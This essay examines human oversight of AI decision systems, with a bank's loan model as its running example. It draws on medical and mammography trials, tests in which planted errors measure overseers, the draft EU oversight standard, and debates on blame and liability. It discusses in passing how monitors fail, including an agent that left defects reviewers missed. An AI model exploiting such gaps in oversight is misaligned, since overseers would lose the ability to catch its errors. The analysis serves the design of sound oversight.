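*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference from 82% that could be due to chance, and did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%. With an AI this accurate, answering first brought no visible overall gain. However, the trial scored the quality of the whole answer,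 not how well doctors resisted bad advice, so answering first may still have protected them from some errors.

Doctors who followed the instructions to decide first spent 92 seconds longer on each case than those who started with the AI. The same delay would add 46 minutes a day for a loan officer with 30 files. The researchers also saw signs that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's, although they had instructed it to analyze the case independently first. A bank that uses a language model for a second opinion should therefore keep the officer's answer out of the model's input.

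The 46 minutes would protect against anchoring and give the officers regular practice at making decisions manually. If the bank kept their first answers on file, it could also see how the model changes their decisions.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A bank can also let the model decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to officers. It usually has to identify the doubtful cases from the model's own output. With a cut-off of 8%, for example, it might refer everyone whose predicted risk of default is between 7% and 9%.

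How much work this saves depends on how well the system's uncertainty matches its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Over 10,000 cases, that is 960 extra reviews, which a bank would not have foreseen from the accuracy figures alone.

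Referring uncertain cases to officers does not catch errors the model makes with high confidence. If version 8 of the credit model wrongly gives a returning parent a risk of 10%, she falls outside the referral range and no officer sees her file. A bank can partly guard against this by also sending officers a random sample of the cases outside that range.

### How a Swedish trial divided the work

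The best evidence for dividing cases between people and an AI system comes from breast cancer screening in southern Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-assisted reading.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report a trial in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In earlier studies of the same software, the top tenth had contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found.

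In the trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the system never cleared a woman by itself. Radiologists knew the system's score from the start, but they read the images once before they saw its marks on suspicious areas. The system showed these marks only for scores of 8 and above. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists had instructions to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Examinations that the system failed to process went to standard reading.

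*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in The Lancet. The counts of readings and detected cancers come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
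| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised no larger share of false alarms. This is a success, but the 80.5% figure needs careful interpretation. The rates in the table imply about 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so the true number of cancers should have been nearly equal. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared only at a later screening, or perhaps never caused trouble. Most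 of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is the stage at which doctors would want to find them.

The arrangement may not work as well in a bank. The Swedish trial used one reader instead of two for most women, but a bank with one officer per loan could save work only by removing that officer, and the trial didn't test AI without a human reader. The researchers could also find missed cancers because women whom the radiologists had cleared might later be diagnosed, whereas a bank gets no such evidence that it wrongly refused a borrower. The trial was also limited to 16 mostly very experienced radiologists at one reading centre, using one brand of mammography machine and one AI system. It tested the scores, the marks and the extra attention to risky cases together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

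### Testing overseers with planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to measure how many its overseers catch. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A bank could do the same by planting loan files that contain errors, as long as it removes those files before any decision takes effect.

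In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. By the error-rate formula, reviewers like these who overrode everything they objected to would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. A useful test therefore needs to include correct cases as well as planted errors, because a manager who knew only the 44% might think the review worthwhile for a much more accurate system.

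Even a sizeable test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors an officer catches. If an officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That is precise enough to identify an officer who approves everything, but not to rank two competent officers.

Realistic errors are hard to invent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in research papers. The models caught the first set too easily, so the researchers made harder errors, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. A bank might likewise plant an income with an extra zero, which any alert officer would notice, and conclude that its oversight works. It couldn't have planted version 8's fault, because nobody at the bank had thought of parental leave.

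Asking overseers how confident they feel can't replace such tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left a defect without any visible sign. They were often highly confident while missing the defect, partly because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a new screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, so a bank that surveyed its officers about such a screen would probably have bought it, even though it didn't make people meaningfully more accurate.

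### Fewer cases and independent evidence

Capping an overseer's workload makes sense because nobody can check an answer properly in 15 seconds. But a cap alone may lead a firm to send fewer cases for review instead of hiring more overseers. Suppose a model refers 600 loans a day to 12 officers, or 50 each, and the bank sets a limit of 24 each. The bank can hire 13 more officers, or it can narrow the range of cases it treats as doubtful until only 288 loans a day reach the existing 12. The second option costs less and satisfies the cap, but the model then decides another 312 loans a day alone. A supervisor who checks caseloads should also check the number of referrals.

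A second reviewer helps most when they judge independently. If two officers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4% of errors. If the second officer copies the first officer's decision half the time, both miss 12%, so the bank pays the same second salary for half the reduction in missed errors.

Screening programmes have tried using AI as the independent reviewer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This detected cancer better than the usual two readers, but unlike the Swedish division of work, it doesn't reduce the number of readings radiologists must do. A bank that wants independent checks on refusals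 could give an officer the applicant's payslips and bank statements without the score. If the officer gets only the data that went into the model, the officer and the model will make the same mistake about parental leave.

### The draft European standard

The EU's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, turns some of these ideas into requirements for companies. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft and lists its contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The section on risk covers overload, conflict, how quickly an overseer must be able to react, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards.

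It also has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system into a safe state. These match the powers in Article 14 of the AI Act, but no heading covers returning to an earlier version of the model.

The most important addition may be a clause on testing for automation bias, since Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily handle human oversight, so the choice of test matters a great deal. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A provider could run a sound test on rested volunteers, and the bank that buys the system could then give its loan officers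 twice as many cases. Laux and Ruschemeier's objection about the division of duties would still apply. The standard's contents mention independence between human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in public places, though independence matters in loan decisions too.

The standard isn't final. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, announced exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards. Under these measures, a draft can skip its formal vote if the public consultation goes well, and comments are deferred to the next version. If they use this route here, an objection that a bank submitted in September may not affect the first edition.

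Companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act only once the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first AI Act standard to be cited covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2 December 2026). Until the oversight standard is ready, companies can use interim advice such as the guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) calls for more openness about how the standards bodies develop these standards.

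### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them. Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

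Green's pessimism about human oversight is too general, though some evidence supports it. The students in Skitka's study added almost nothing to their automated aid, and most of the bail judges in another study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But call screeners in Allegheny County did resist faulty scores, and loan officers with information that the model lacked increased profits. EU law also gives his claim about legitimacy mixed support. The Commission's draft guidelines keep a credit model in the high-risk category even if an officer signs every decision, but they exempt a tool that detects anomalies in grid data when a human operator checks the results, which is the kind of case Green warns about.

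The Swedish trial shows that much of his proposal is practical. Researchers decided in advance that the detection rate had to exceed 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and they checked it after 80,000 women had enrolled. They tested radiologists and AI together, as the programme would use them. A bank can't run a trial that size for every version of a model, but it could test its officers on a few hundred files with known answers and repeat the test when the model or the caseload changes significantly.

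Such a rule would need to define effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and performing better with it than either the person or the system would alone. A control room may need only the ability to take over, so it would be unreasonable to ban its forecasting tool because engineers can't improve on its forecasts from day to day. The rule should also apply the same test to the existing process. If officers working by hand wrongly refuse more applicants than the model does, keeping the model out until its oversight is perfect would hurt applicants.

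Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a bank with dozens of models, many of which it keeps secret for good commercial reasons. For banks, a supervisor could examine the same evidence privately, although applicants would then have to trust the supervisor.

### Who takes the blame?

In the best-known account of misplaced blame, a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest the controls takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

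A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, supports her argument but also shows a limit to it. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's learned software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver therefore had some power to prevent the death. But the investigators also criticised Uber, which had cut its crews from two people to one and did too little about the complacency that long, uneventful drives produce. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

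Financial regulators fined Knight Capital and Citigroup for weak controls, even though the losses began with a technician's slip at Knight and a trader's typing error at Citigroup. In both cases, regulators could enforce specific duties that the rules placed on the firm. Article 26 of the AI Act places some such duties on deployers by requiring them to ensure that overseers have competence, authority and support. A bank officer who confirmed a bad refusal after 90 seconds could then point to their caseload, provided the bank had kept a record of it.

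### Accountability, unusual cases and the right to a person

Defenders of oversight reply that someone should answer for a decision, and that people with something at stake take more care. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found some support for the second claim in an experiment. When paid for accuracy, people asked the AI for advice less often, gave more accurate answers, and admitted somewhat more often that they didn't know.

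Those people could earn money by being right, but a bank is more likely to blame a loan officer for a bad loan than for a wrongful refusal. Accountability could therefore lead officers to refuse more loans without deciding more carefully. To avoid this, the bank would have to judge officers on a sample of both approvals and refusals, with a second person deciding each sampled case from the documents.

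People can also handle cases that a model's training data never covered. Good evidence supports this argument when the overseer knows something relevant, like the officer who reads a letter about parental leave. The argument is weaker when the case only feels unusual, because judges and loan officers have often been wrong to trust that feeling.

The case for a right to a human decision rests on more than accuracy. Someone who is refused a home loan may reasonably want another person to listen and take responsibility for the answer, even if that person is wrong slightly more often. The legal scholar Aziz Huq disagreed in a 2020 article, arguing that people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, but they can measure the extra errors and time that the right would involve.

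A right to human review on request takes much less staff time than routine human approval of every decision. If a bank's loan officer spends five minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations, the work takes 833 hours. If 300 refused applicants ask for a new decision and each review takes 20 minutes, it takes 100 hours. The officer also has a reason to look closely, because the applicant has said what is wrong. But people who don't understand the refusal letter, or who have no time to complain, don't benefit from this right, so the bank still has to check groups of decisions for faults.

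### Hard limits, or fewer human checks

Some critics would rely less on human attention and more on technical limits. Citigroup's hard blocks and the five-second pause in the flash crash support this view, since both worked without anyone understanding the cause. But limits suit only dangers that people can express in advance as a number, which rules out wrongful refusals. People also have to keep the limits up to date, which Citigroup failed to do.

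Others would remove human checks that cause delay, as Waymo did when it reduced its cars' requests for confirmation. Many organisations still let AI agents take only a few steps without a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Whether such checks are worth the delay depends on how often they change the outcome for the better. Suppose remote staff confirm 10,000 crossings and stop a car twice. If both stops were wrong, the company loses nothing by dropping the check, but if either prevented a collision, it may lose a great deal. The company therefore needs records that show whether the stops prevented a collision.

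For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who oversee software agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They also did part of their oversight beforehand, by limiting what an agent could do and planning the work with it. For fast systems, this early work seems a better use of people than watching, though it wouldn't be enough for a credit model.

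### Can penalties make oversight real?

A buyer can't easily tell whether a provider's human overseers are good. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models one possible answer, in which the provider promises to pay the client if the service fails. A provider with poor overseers would find this promise too expensive, so making it would signal quality.

The promised payment has to exceed the client's loss, because clients can't always prove a failure. If a failure costs a client €100,000 and the client can prove it half the time, a promise of €100,000 pays an average of only €50,000 per failure, so the provider must promise €200,000 to cover the loss on average. In general, the payment must be at least v/θ, where v is the value at stake and θ is the chance of proving the failure. If the overseers check the AI's work with a similar AI, the two systems will share some errors, which lowers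 θ and raises the necessary payment.

Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the loss. English courts allow it unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and Bauer supposes that keeping human overseers capable could count as one. But courts would recognise this interest only if they saw such promises working in a market, and the promises work only if courts enforce them. The model can therefore settle in either of two states, one in which courts enforce large promised payments and one in which they award only the loss. If insurers withdraw for long enough, the market can fall into the second state and stay there even after cover returns.

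The mathematics holds on these assumptions, and Bauer had a computer check its core, but the assumptions are much less secure. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest, chose the model's numbers by calibration rather than estimating them from court decisions, and runs a firm that sells compliance advice. Bauer also concedes that the trap can cost no more than drafting the contracts differently to avoid the rule on penalties. Finally, Bauer treats a liability promise as the only way to certify that overseers are capable, but an auditor could plant 50 errors and count how many the overseers catch.

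These objections don't change the arithmetic about proof, which applies to public penalties too. A fine equal to the harm is too small to deter if the authority can prove only one failure in ten. The AI Act doesn't tie its fines to the loss, and a breach of the main high-risk duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the authority still has to prove the breach. Time stamps on each decision and results from tests with planted errors would help it far more than a certificate that staff had attended a course on automation bias.
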